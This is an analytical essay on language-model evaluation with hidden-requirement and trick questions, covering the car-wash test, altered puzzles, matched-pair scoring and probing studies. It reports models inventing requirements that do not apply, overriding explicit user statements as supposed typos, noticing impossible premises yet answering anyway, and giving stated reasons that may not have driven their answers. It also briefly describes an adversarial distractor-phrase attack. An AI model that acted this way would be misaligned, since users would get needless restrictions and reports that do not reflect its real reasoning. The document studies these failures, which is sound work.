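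Jang and colleagues gave models 80 simplified logic puzzles and had another model judge whether the opening of each response took account of the puzzle's conditions. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B did so 96 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent of its answers were right. With reasoning mode off, the figures were 84 and 68 per cent. Most of its wrong answers in reasoning mode therefore can't be due to overlooking the change. Reasoning also lowered the scores of several other models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way.

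Jang and colleagues found that some models' reasoning text does attribute unusual conditions to typing or translation errors, which they call "Input Distrust". One puzzle, based on Fibonacci's problem about multiplying rabbits, begins with a pair that is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual sequence. Defenders say a model that answers "walk" is making the same inference.

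This is the best evidence for the defenders in the work on altered puzzles, but it doesn't make the answers good. A user is unlikely to write "permanently" when they mean "temporarily". In another case, the puzzle included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", and the model treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A sentence that rules out the familiar puzzle is about as clear a sign of intent as a user can give, so models that override it are considering what the user meant but getting it badly wrong.

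It also matters whether the final answer mentions the original puzzle. A person who corrects a question usually says so ("I assume you mean towards each other"), which lets the asker object. Malek and colleagues found that between 14 and 40 of each model's 97 answers were wrong and reproduced the original solution almost exactly, sometimes without acknowledging any difference. Failing to mention the difference doesn't prove that a model was recalling the original solution, because models also leave doubts out of their final answers when a question has a false premise.

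Neither explanation fits o1's response to the puzzle with 15 purple chameleons. The model used the new number, so it neither corrected the question nor recited the old answer. It correctly answered "yes", but it relied on the method it recalled from the original puzzle. It calculated a quantity that stays the same whenever two chameleons meet, found that this quantity didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. That doesn't follow, because passing this check doesn't guarantee that a suitable sequence of meetings exists. Pairing off the chameleons would have been enough to solve the puzzle.

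### Details that have no bearing on the answer

Testers can also leave a problem intact and add an irrelevant detail. GSM-NoOp, a 2024 test by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with school arithmetic. In a problem of this kind, a farmer might pick 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, with five of Tuesday's apples smaller than average. The model has to work out how many apples she picked in total. The answer is 70, but a model that subtracts the five small apples gets 65. Malek and colleagues write that adding irrelevant information lowered the scores of the models in common use.

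The mistake may be excusable under Grice's maxims, because a listener who expects cooperation may assume that the farmer's small apples matter somehow. Perhaps she can't sell them and doesn't count them. This assumption is especially natural in a school exercise, like the one about the ship captain's age.

The excuse explains why a reader might look for a use for the five apples, but not why the reader should subtract them. "How many did she pick?" includes small apples on any ordinary reading. If the farmer wanted to leave them out, she would have to say so under the maxim of Quantity. Listeners also know that people include details for colour. Someone who asks an assistant to split a restaurant bill may well mention that the soup was cold without expecting the assistant to reduce its price.

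Later experiments used additions that are harder to read as relevant. Malek and colleagues added sentences about uninvolved people to arithmetic puzzles, such as one saying that someone "is very generous and enjoys sharing food with others". When the puzzles included four such people, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 per cent within five attempts with no extra sentences and 25 per cent with sixty. Each figure comes from only 20 puzzles. The extra sentences also made the text much longer, so some of the drop may come from difficulty finding the useful facts rather than from mistakes about relevance.

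*Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often* (2025), a blog post, describes an experiment in which researchers added a single remark to prompts, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The remark is too short for length to explain the results, and no cooperative reader would think it affects a calculation. It also often made DeepSeek R1 write a much longer response. However, the researchers had searched for phrases that confused a cheaper model and kept 574 prompts that worked, so the threefold increase in errors measures what a deliberate attack can do. An ordinary user's stray remark would probably do less harm.

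Irrelevant numbers can also make a model less likely to identify a task as impossible. For arithmetic, the most direct test of the relevance objection would be to compare a problem in which the farmer throws away the five small apples before she counts with one in which she keeps them. A model that works out what each detail is for should subtract five only in the first problem. If it subtracts five in both, it is using every number it gets, an error that Grice's maxims don't justify.

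## Hidden requirements: does the answer change when the requirement is removed?

In February 2026, Opper's car wash test was used to ask 53 models a single question. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings with no system prompt, and required every model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive", the right answer. Over ten further runs, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 never chose "drive".

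The models chose "drive" in 106 of the 530 repeated answers, or 20 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the first run, although Wunderlich describes the repeated runs as worse. The repetition showed that one answer reveals little about a particular model. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run and wrong in all ten that followed, while Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times.

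Even ten "walk" answers in a row don't show that a model can't answer "drive". A model that chooses "drive" a quarter of the time will give only "walk" answers in about one of every 18 sets of ten. Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models is therefore too strong.

Opper also stands to gain from the result, because Wunderlich's article recommends giving models worked examples and background information, and Opper sells tools for doing that. But the company published every answer, so anyone can check the counts.

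### The reasons the models gave

Opper's *10x run results* includes the reason given for each of the 530 answers. Nearly all of the 424 "walk" answers have the same few reasons: walking 50 metres takes less than a minute, starting and parking a car takes longer, and walking saves fuel and is good exercise.

If the models had imagined a situation in which walking made sense, some of their reasons should mention it. About a dozen do, all from Claude models. They suggest walking over first to pay or to see how long the queue is. Claude Opus 4.1 gave such a reason in five of its ten runs. In one, it noted that the user could drive the car there for the wash, but recommended walking "if the question is about how to get there initially". This is very close to the long chain of reasoning from Grice's maxims to "walk", which starts with noticing that the car has to come along.

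However, a dozen answers are less than 3 per cent of the total. None of the 424 stated outright that the car was already at the car wash, which is the situation defenders usually describe, though a few implied it by having the user drive the clean car home. Several others fit no situation, because they assumed the user would have the car along while walking. One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasons was that walking would let the user "easily transport your car to the car wash location". Mistral's medium-sized model recommended walking partly because the user could inspect the outside of the car on the way.

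The models' stated reasons may not have caused their answers. In Opper's *1x run results*, Sonar's stated reason for choosing "drive" was that so short a walk has a negligible environmental impact whereas driving burns fuel. In the later runs, it gave much the same reason for choosing "walk". Wunderlich's description of the method also leaves open whether the models wrote their reasons before or after choosing, and a reason written afterwards can't have influenced the choice. The lack of innocent explanations is therefore only moderate evidence against the intent objection.

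A model can also give the right answer without noticing the hidden requirement, since one that favours driving for any errand would get a perfect score on this test. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is older and smaller than most of the models it outscored, chose "drive" over walking to the car wash in all ten runs. Its usual reason was that driving is "more convenient", and one response mentioned that a walker might get wet or dirty. Some of its reasons mention getting the car to the car wash, but most would apply just as well to a trip to the cinema.

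### Scoring both versions of a question

Asking about a nearly identical errand that doesn't need the car can catch such a model. Li, Zhang and colleagues built *The Model Says Walk* around this comparison. Each question has two versions, one in which the hidden requirement applies ("Active") and one in which it does not ("Removed"). For illustration, suppose someone has bought a sofa at a shop five minutes away and asks whether to carry it home or hire a van. If "sofa" becomes "cushion", the right answer changes from hiring a van to carrying it.

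The scoring follows one option, the one that respects the requirement, through both versions. In the example this is the van.

- p_A is the proportion of answers that choose this option when the requirement applies.
- p_R is the proportion that choose it when the requirement does not apply.

The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always recommends the van has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is zero. Selectivity is also zero for a model that never recommends the van or that chooses by coin toss. Only a model that changes its answer when the facts change can have a selectivity near 1. Kamas and colleagues similarly compared undistorted and distorted versions of the Moses question.

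Selectivity converts easily into an ordinary accuracy score. The model is right in a proportion p_A of the Active versions and 1 − p_R of the Removed ones. The average of the two is its balanced accuracy:

(p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A conventional test uses only the Active versions and reports p_A. Its score exceeds the balanced one by

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2

The right-hand side is half the difference between p_R, the rate at which the model wrongly applies the requirement, and 1 − p_A, the rate at which it misses the requirement. A conventional test therefore overstates the performance of any model that wrongly applies the requirement more often than it misses it.

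In the paired test, Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, giving a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. A conventional test would give it a perfect score, which is too high by 0.09.

### What happens as the distance grows

Li and colleagues first examined how seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weigh distance against the requirement. They did not have the models write answers. They measured how probable each model made the word "walk" and the word "drive" immediately after the question, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

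s = ln [P(walk) / P(drive)]

A positive score means that the model prefers "walk". The score was calculated at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where nothing requires a car.

If the requirement determined the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. In six of the seven models, it began positive and fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee shop score did. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across the seven models. The car wash curve was lower, so the models switched to "drive" at shorter distances.

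| Model | First tested distance at which it preferred "drive" to the car wash | The same for the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | not within 100 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

Changing the errand from a coffee shop to a car wash greatly reduced Qwen3-32B's preference for walking, but not enough to make driving the more probable answer. At 10 metres, the model gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for the coffee shop and about 130 times for the car wash.

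Replacing parts of the question gave a similar result. Changing "get my car washed" to "buy a coffee" reverses the right answer, but it moved the score much less than changing the distance to 100 kilometres, which doesn't affect the right answer. The two changes are hard to compare because 100 kilometres is so extreme. With vaguer substitutes ("take care of something", "not far from my home"), the distance phrase still mattered more in six of the seven models. Li and colleagues treat these ratios as only a rough ranking.

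The measurements record which answer a model prefers before it has written anything, and this can differ from the answer a user would see. In these measurements, GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking even when the coffee was 100 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for all six wordings of the car wash question, but in Opper's test, where it also had to write a reason, it chose "walk" nine times out of ten.

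The researchers found the same pattern when the errand was buying petrol or replacing a flat tyre, though those questions are less convincing. A driver who has run out of petrol may well walk to the garage with a can. In their list of hidden requirements, the researchers count driving on a flat tyre as a mistake, and the owner could take the wheel off and roll it 80 metres.

Other kinds of requirements had more influence. In one variation, the user has bought something too heavy to carry, and the distance home ranges from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. Four of six models preferred the sensible option at every distance. In another, a cheaper business can't provide the service the user needs, and five of the six preferred the suitable business no matter how much the other would save. The cue still influenced the scores, but in most models it never outweighed the requirement.

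### Five kinds of requirement

Li and colleagues tested more kinds of requirement by giving 500 prompts to 14 models ten times each. Of the prompts, 142 are everyday questions with a hidden requirement, and the rest are either variations on those questions or control questions. They sort the requirements into five families.

| Family | Example of what the model has to notice | Average accuracy when the requirement applies (%) |
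|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7 |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |

The car wash question belongs to the presence family, which is the hardest for models, so results on it overstate how often models overlook practical requirements in general. Results for this family also range from 29 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

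For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue. In the car wash question, the strong version puts the car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", and the weak one puts it about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70 per cent with the strong cue to 84 per cent with the weak one, as one would expect if the cue competes with the requirement. The weak version also illustrates the scoring problem, because anyone would drive two miles to a car wash even without thinking about where the car has to be.

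The 500 prompts include 141 rewritten versions with the requirement removed. The models did worse on these, averaging 74 per cent compared with 84 per cent on the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 89 to 63 per cent. The two GPT-OSS models did better once the requirement was removed, which suggests that they tend to choose the convenient option.

These rewrites can change more than the requirement, so they don't establish much about individual models. In one, the user's whole errand changes from getting the car washed to collecting a gift card from the counter. Another language model graded the answers, and two people who regraded a sample agreed with it less often when the requirement had been removed.

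### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter set of 100 pairs called CORE-100. The two versions in a pair differ in one relevant fact and by at most two words in length. The model must choose between two stated options, so a simple program can score the answer without interpreting it. The researchers also varied which option came first.

Twenty trained raters judged the questions, with five raters for each version. In each round, no rater saw both versions of a pair. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters for the Active version preferred one option and at least four of the five for the Removed version preferred the other. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

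Hidden-requirement questions with one clear answer were hard to write, and only 54 of the first 100 candidates passed the first round. The researchers dropped one about chlorinating a swimming pool because household bleach would work, and one about watch batteries because many jewellers replace them. The car wash scenario failed the checks even after a rewrite, so they dropped it from the 500-prompt set. The published explanation leaves out which check it failed. Raters may have disagreed about the answer or found the wording unnatural. Either would give some support to the social media user who called the original an unclear example.

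Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table lists them by balanced accuracy, with the raters' answers for comparison.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
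| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

A conventional test would overstate the performance of all ten models by 0.04 to 0.11 and would rank them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on p_A but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 detects hidden requirements more often than GPT-OSS-120B but is slightly worse at distinguishing when they apply.

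The best model did about as well as the human raters, but the human scores are not an independent benchmark because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. They threw out any pair on which more than one rater in five dissented, which by itself guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. The raters were also trained and given written instructions, unlike the members of the public in Opper's survey.

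Presence requirements were again the hardest. Across the ten models, p_A averaged 0.73 for the 16 presence pairs and between 0.92 and almost 1 for the other families. GPT-5.4 answered every Active question in the other four families correctly, but answered Active presence questions correctly only 47 per cent of the time. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose "drive" 46 per cent of the time on average.

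Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had perfect scores on the Active presence questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 69 per cent of them correctly, though it never chose "drive" in ten attempts at Opper's question. It could clearly give the right kind of answer, and Opper's viral question alone gave a poor idea of how it handles questions of this kind.

### Applying a requirement that isn't there

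Even the strongest models often acted on a hidden requirement that didn't apply, an error called over-application, which p_R measures. Going by each model's most frequent answer to each version, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its choice correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs and chose the option that respected the requirement both times in the other 19. Llama 4 Scout changed its choice correctly in 41 pairs, chose the option that respected the requirement both times in 39, and chose the convenient option both times in 19.

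When judging what a model understands, applying a hidden requirement where it is absent matters as much as missing it where it is present, because in both cases the answer didn't change with the facts. If a model recommends a van for moving a sofa and also for moving a cushion, the first answer is no evidence that it considered the sofa's weight. It may have done so, but a general tendency to recommend vans would have produced the same answer. BullshitBench has the same weakness because it contains no sensible questions, so it can't distinguish a model that recognizes nonsense from one that objects to every question.

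The two errors can harm users to very different degrees. Over-application does little harm when it causes a needless drive of 50 metres, but more when it makes a model rule out a sound plan, for instance by sending the user past a suitable shop. Balanced accuracy counts both errors equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm bad advice would do.

Over-application can also be the more common error in practice, because most questions have no catch. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 questions contain a hidden requirement. A model with GPT-5.4's error rates would miss the requirement in about 8 of them and invent one in about 275 of the other 900. The estimate of 275 is certainly too high for ordinary conversation, because the Removed questions are close copies of questions with a real catch, and most everyday questions don't resemble trick questions. But even if the rate of over-application were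 a tenth as high, the model would still invent more requirements than it missed.

Caution might explain much of this. If a model can't determine whether a requirement applies, it is reasonable to choose the option that works either way. The van can also carry a cushion home, and driving also gets the user to a place he could have walked to. In the Removed versions, though, the question includes the fact that settles whether the requirement applies, and the human raters mostly noticed it.

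### Consequences for the three explanations

The matched pairs rule out the simplest version of the claim that models lack the relevant knowledge. On presence questions, models chose the option that satisfies the requirement 73 per cent of the time on average when the requirement applied and 19 per cent when it didn't. If they had no knowledge that an object must be present, the two rates would be equal. The two versions of each question share nearly all their words, so a vague association between cars and driving can't explain the difference.

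That average covers very different models, however. Llama 4 Scout chose the right option in only 28 per cent of the Active presence questions, so it may have little or no grasp of these requirements. When the researchers added a clause stating the requirement, the model's accuracy on all Active questions rose from 80 to 97 per cent, while an irrelevant clause of similar length made no difference. The added clause must have corrected most of the model's errors on presence questions as well. It may have supplied a fact the model lacked or drawn attention to one it already had.

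The explanation that a cue overrides the requirement fits the misses much better. Distance influenced the seven open-weight models far more than it should have, and weaker cues brought fewer errors. But it can't account for over-application, because the cue and the correct answer agree once the requirement is removed. If the sofa is replaced with a cushion and the shop is five minutes away, a model influenced by the short distance would correctly recommend carrying the cushion. Some models still recommend the van. The models must therefore have at least two tendencies, one towards the convenient option and one towards the cautious option, whose relative strength varies with the model and the question.

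The intent objection is weakest as a general excuse. It holds only if a reasonable listener would prefer the alternative reading, but for every Active question in these 100 pairs, at least four out of five raters gave the answer that respected the requirement. The models still missed some of those questions. This result doesn't validate hidden-requirement questions in general, because the researchers had discarded the ones on which people disagreed, but it shows that models go wrong even on questions that people find clear.

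Models go wrong mainly on presence questions, and defenders can still cite this as evidence that models look for a situation in which the question makes sense. An unstated circumstance can make sense of a presence question, because the car might already be at the car wash, but no such assumption makes a sofa light enough to carry. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same pattern would appear if models had simply read a great deal of advice about short distances and very little about bringing the car. The reasons in Opper's data favour this second explanation for most models, with Claude Opus 4.1 as a partial exception.

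Over-application may also come partly from reading intent. A short question with two labelled options looks like a quiz, and people taking a quiz expect a catch. A model that has learned this pattern may treat the cushion question as if it had a hidden requirement because it has inferred that the asker is setting a quiz. A tester could check this by putting the same pairs into ordinary requests for help with a day's errands and seeing whether p_R falls.

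The forced choice also doesn't show whether a model considered both readings, which a defender would want to know, because the model could not ask where the car was or answer "drive, unless it's already there". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the format is narrower than real advice and that results for the July 2026 versions of these models may not hold for later ones. The questions are all in English, and Claude drafted them, though neither Claude model scored highest.

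These behavioural results show how far an answer depends on the requirement, but not whether a model that missed the requirement had registered it internally. To investigate this, three of the same researchers examined the internal activity of two open-weight models (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*).

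## Whether the model has the knowledge it failed to use

The title of Li, Krishnan and Padman's paper makes the strong claim that language models know the constraint but do not use it. The claim relies on the distinction between competence and performance, which psychologists often need when they study babies and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity. But when psychologists showed them a kind of puppet show, they stared longer, as if surprised, at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They probably knew that things fall, but dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

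A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn it is better evidence of a missing ability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a human voice.

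Firestone asks for the same care when researchers compare people with machines, and takes most of his examples from image recognition. Some programs that could only choose from a fixed list of labels identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed to show that they process images quite differently from people. But when an experiment made people choose from labels on that list too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

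### What can get in the way

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily accept that a model can answer correctly without the relevant competence, but too seldom consider that a model may have it and still answer incorrectly.

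The form of the task may keep a model from using what it knows. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when a tester compares the probabilities they assign to each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A model that can't reply in the required format may still assign the right completion a higher probability. The same may be true of the car wash question, where GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability in one test but usually chose "walk" in another that also asked for a reason.

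Too little computation before the answer can also keep a model from using what it knows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the tester likes. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

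The obstacle most relevant to the dispute over trick questions is interference between two ways of solving a problem. Researchers have trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can develop a general method while memorized answers from its training still cause errors on new sums, until further training removes them. Similarly, a chat assistant's model might be able to work out that the car has to come along, but also have a habit of answering "walk or drive?" based on distance. The results from small networks show that such a conflict is possible, but not that it happens in models thousands of times larger.

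*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to excuse human errors as lapses of performance while counting a model's errors against its competence. Few people would say that someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses doesn't know the story of Noah. A critic who excuses that answer needs a reason to treat a model's answer of "walk" differently. One possible reason is that the person can usually name Noah when asked directly. A tester can check a model's knowledge in the same way.

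### What unused knowledge is worth

Sceptics can reply that knowledge matters little if it never affects what a system does. Li and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that a model reasons about a hidden constraint only if its answers follow the constraint where it applies and disregard it elsewhere. By that definition, a model that can state the constraint but ignores it when answering has not reasoned about it.

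The reply also points to a weakness in defining competence by performance under ideal conditions. A prompt that says "remember to take the car" creates excellent conditions for answering "drive", but a model that gives that answer has shown little more than an ability to read. Unless the definition limits how much help the tester may give, a model can fail any number of times and still count as competent. Gwern's rule that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge similarly allows for any amount of failure.

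Millière and Rathkopf would not call a system competent at addition if it only looked up memorized sums, because it couldn't handle a new one. By the same standard, a model that can recite "a car wash needs a car" but never apply it has very little competence. A model that applies the fact after a general instruction to check what a task requires has considerably more, since the instruction doesn't mention cars. Its failure would also be easier to fix, perhaps with one sentence in the system prompt. The amount and kind of help a model needs are therefore more informative than whether it can ever succeed.

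### Instructions that help, and where they stop helping

In Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 6 times out of 20 when the prompt stated where the car was, and 17 times out of 20 when the prompt instead had it write out the situation, the task, the action and the result as four steps. Combining the two gave 19 correct answers, and adding further background, such as a recent road trip, gave 20, though these last gains are small enough to be chance. The general procedure helped more than the missing facts did, as one would expect if the model had the knowledge and wasn't using it.

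In about a tenth of the wrong answers, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking, which shows directly that it had the knowledge it failed to use. One of these responses read, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive."

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the same instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 100 out of 100 with the instruction alone, but mostly failed with the instruction inside the system prompt of InterviewMate, Jo's product for coaching people through job interviews. That prompt has more than 60 lines, and its other instructions include "Lead with specifics" and a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers. With it, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs for one user profile and in 6 of 20 for another.

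Jo also counted how many responses mentioned that the car had to be there. With the more successful profile, 7 of the 20 did, but only 2 of those 7 recommended driving. Another 4 responses recommended driving without mentioning the requirement. If mentioning the requirement were unrelated to recommending driving, about 2 responses (6 × 7 / 20) would be expected to do both. The sample is tiny and a program scored the responses by matching phrases, but in these runs the requirement does not seem to have determined the answer even when the model stated it.

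Jo suspects that the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons. In a separate trial with a similar prompt, a response began "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the user had to drive the car there, and ended by telling him to drive. A language model can't change a token it has already produced, so reasoning that follows the opening answer can't change that answer. The explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by changing only the order of the answer and the reasoning. The long prompt also told the model that it was a candidate in a job interview, which could have changed how it interpreted the question.

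Neither study also asked about an errand that doesn't need the car, so the instruction might have led the model to recommend driving for every errand. That is unlikely here, because all 100 responses mentioned the requirement, but the result shows only that the model can apply the requirement when it holds.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* looks for unused knowledge on a much larger scale. Its test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 impossible tasks, padded with an average of six numbers each. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel that must stay open at the bottom, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what it will cost. In another, the user plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve his mark in an exam he has already taken. The only correct response is to say that the task is impossible and stop, whereas the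 car wash question has a workable answer.

The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this on 54.8 per cent of the tasks, and eight models did so on fewer than 30 per cent. The researchers kept only tasks that had already defeated a strong model, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The kinds of failure are more informative. A judging model distinguished between responses in which the model noticed the problem early but did the calculation anyway, noticed it only after focusing on the numbers, or never noticed it.

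| Model | Avoided the trap (%) | Noticed early but complied (%) | Noticed late (%) | Never noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 22 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27 | 44 | 7 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 24 | 42 | 9 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 33 | 9 | 43 |

The last two columns are estimates based on the assumption that the paper's published rate of outright misses also includes the responses classed as noticing late. Otherwise the classes would add up to more than 100 per cent.

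GLM-5.1 missed the problem about as rarely as Claude Opus 4.7 but avoided only half as many traps, mainly because it often noticed the problem and answered anyway. Ignorance can't explain those responses. The model seems instead to have been accommodating the user, who had asked for a calculation. If it mentions the open funnel before working out the trips, the user at least has a chance to find a bucket. However, the judging model also read any reasoning text that the tested model exposed, so in some cases the objection may have appeared only there and not in the final answer.

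Tasks with more numbers had lower avoidance rates, both overall and within each of the four task types. That fits the idea that conspicuous details override what the model knows. But these were different tasks, not the same task with numbers added, so the ones with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

### Asking the same models again

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers took every case in which one of four models had noticed the trap early but complied, and prompted the model again in three ways. In the first, they added a hint that the task might contain an impossible premise and told the model to assess this before answering. In the second, they told the model that the question was a trap and that it should identify the impossible premise and not attempt the task. In the third, they dropped the task and asked only about the fact the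 trap relied on, such as whether a funnel can hold sand.

| How the researchers asked again | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hint (% correct) | 98.8 | 92.9 | 60.1 | 89.6 |
| With the trap revealed (% correct) | 98.9 | 92.8 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| With the bare question (% correct) | 96.5 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 |

The models answered more than 90 per cent of these cases correctly when the researchers revealed the trap or asked the bare question. The paper concludes that the models have "a failure of elicitation, not competence". This is convincing for the cases it examined but hardly surprising, because the models had already shown that they recognized the problem and could be expected to do so again when the question was easier.

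The experiment left out every case in which a model noticed late or not at all. The cases it covered make up about 60 per cent of GLM-5.1's failures, but only 24 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's and 21 per cent of DeepSeek R1's. Sceptics would point to the cases in which a model never noticed, and some of those may well reflect missing knowledge. According to an appendix, which is more cautiously worded than the paper's conclusion, such comparisons don't by themselves establish a causal claim about internal knowledge.

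An easy extension would be to ask the bare question of models that missed the trap outright. The test should include some things that are possible, such as a bucket holding sand, because the researchers' bare questions were all about impossibilities, and a model that called everything impossible would have done well on them.

### Looking inside the model

A probe may find evidence in a model's internal activity that it detected something, even when its answer gives no sign of this. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used probes to study ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but "book" removes it for anyone who knows that people don't see with books.

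The researchers asked four small models whether such sentences were ambiguous. On sentences built like the telescope example, average accuracy ranged from 36 to 53 per cent, and the model with the highest score said "yes" to almost everything. Probes on two of the models did far better on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. They were right at least 90 per cent of the time when they used the activity at the last noun or the final full stop, and 85 to 90 per cent of the time when they used the activity at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Information that could have settled the question was therefore present when the models began to answer, but their answers didn't reflect it.

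The probes' success is weaker evidence of hidden understanding than it seems. Each probe learned from more than a hundred labelled sentences, while the models had to answer without any examples, which is the kind of mismatch Firestone warns about. All the variants came from one sentence, so a probe could succeed by recognizing words for things people look through, even if the model did not represent ambiguity itself.

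Millière and Rathkopf also caution more generally that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does. A stronger test is to change the network's internal activity and check whether its answer changes too. Kwon's 2026 experiment with messages about birdhouses did this and found that strengthening one pattern of activity made the models respect the senders' wishes more often. For the car wash question, a researcher would need to find a pattern that represents the need for the car and then strengthen it. If the pattern does what it appears to, the answer should change to "drive" for someone who wants a wash but not for someone who wants to buy a gift card at the counter.

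### Why one set of prompts worked and another mostly didn't

If models have knowledge that they don't use, telling them to use it should help. SaliTrap tested three such instructions on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's real-world requirements, and to stop if they didn't. The second required it to say whether the task was feasible before anything else. The third warned that the question might contain a hidden premise that was impossible in reality.

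| Added instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided the trap (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided the trap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| Check the requirements | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| Warning of an impossible premise | 47.8 | 34.7 |

The instruction to check requirements also cut GLM-5.1's published rate of outright misses from 27.1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This result covers the tasks that the re-asking experiment left out, so it is better evidence that the model had much of the knowledge it had failed to use. A model couldn't raise its score just by refusing everything, because a response had to identify the actual flaw to count as avoiding the trap.

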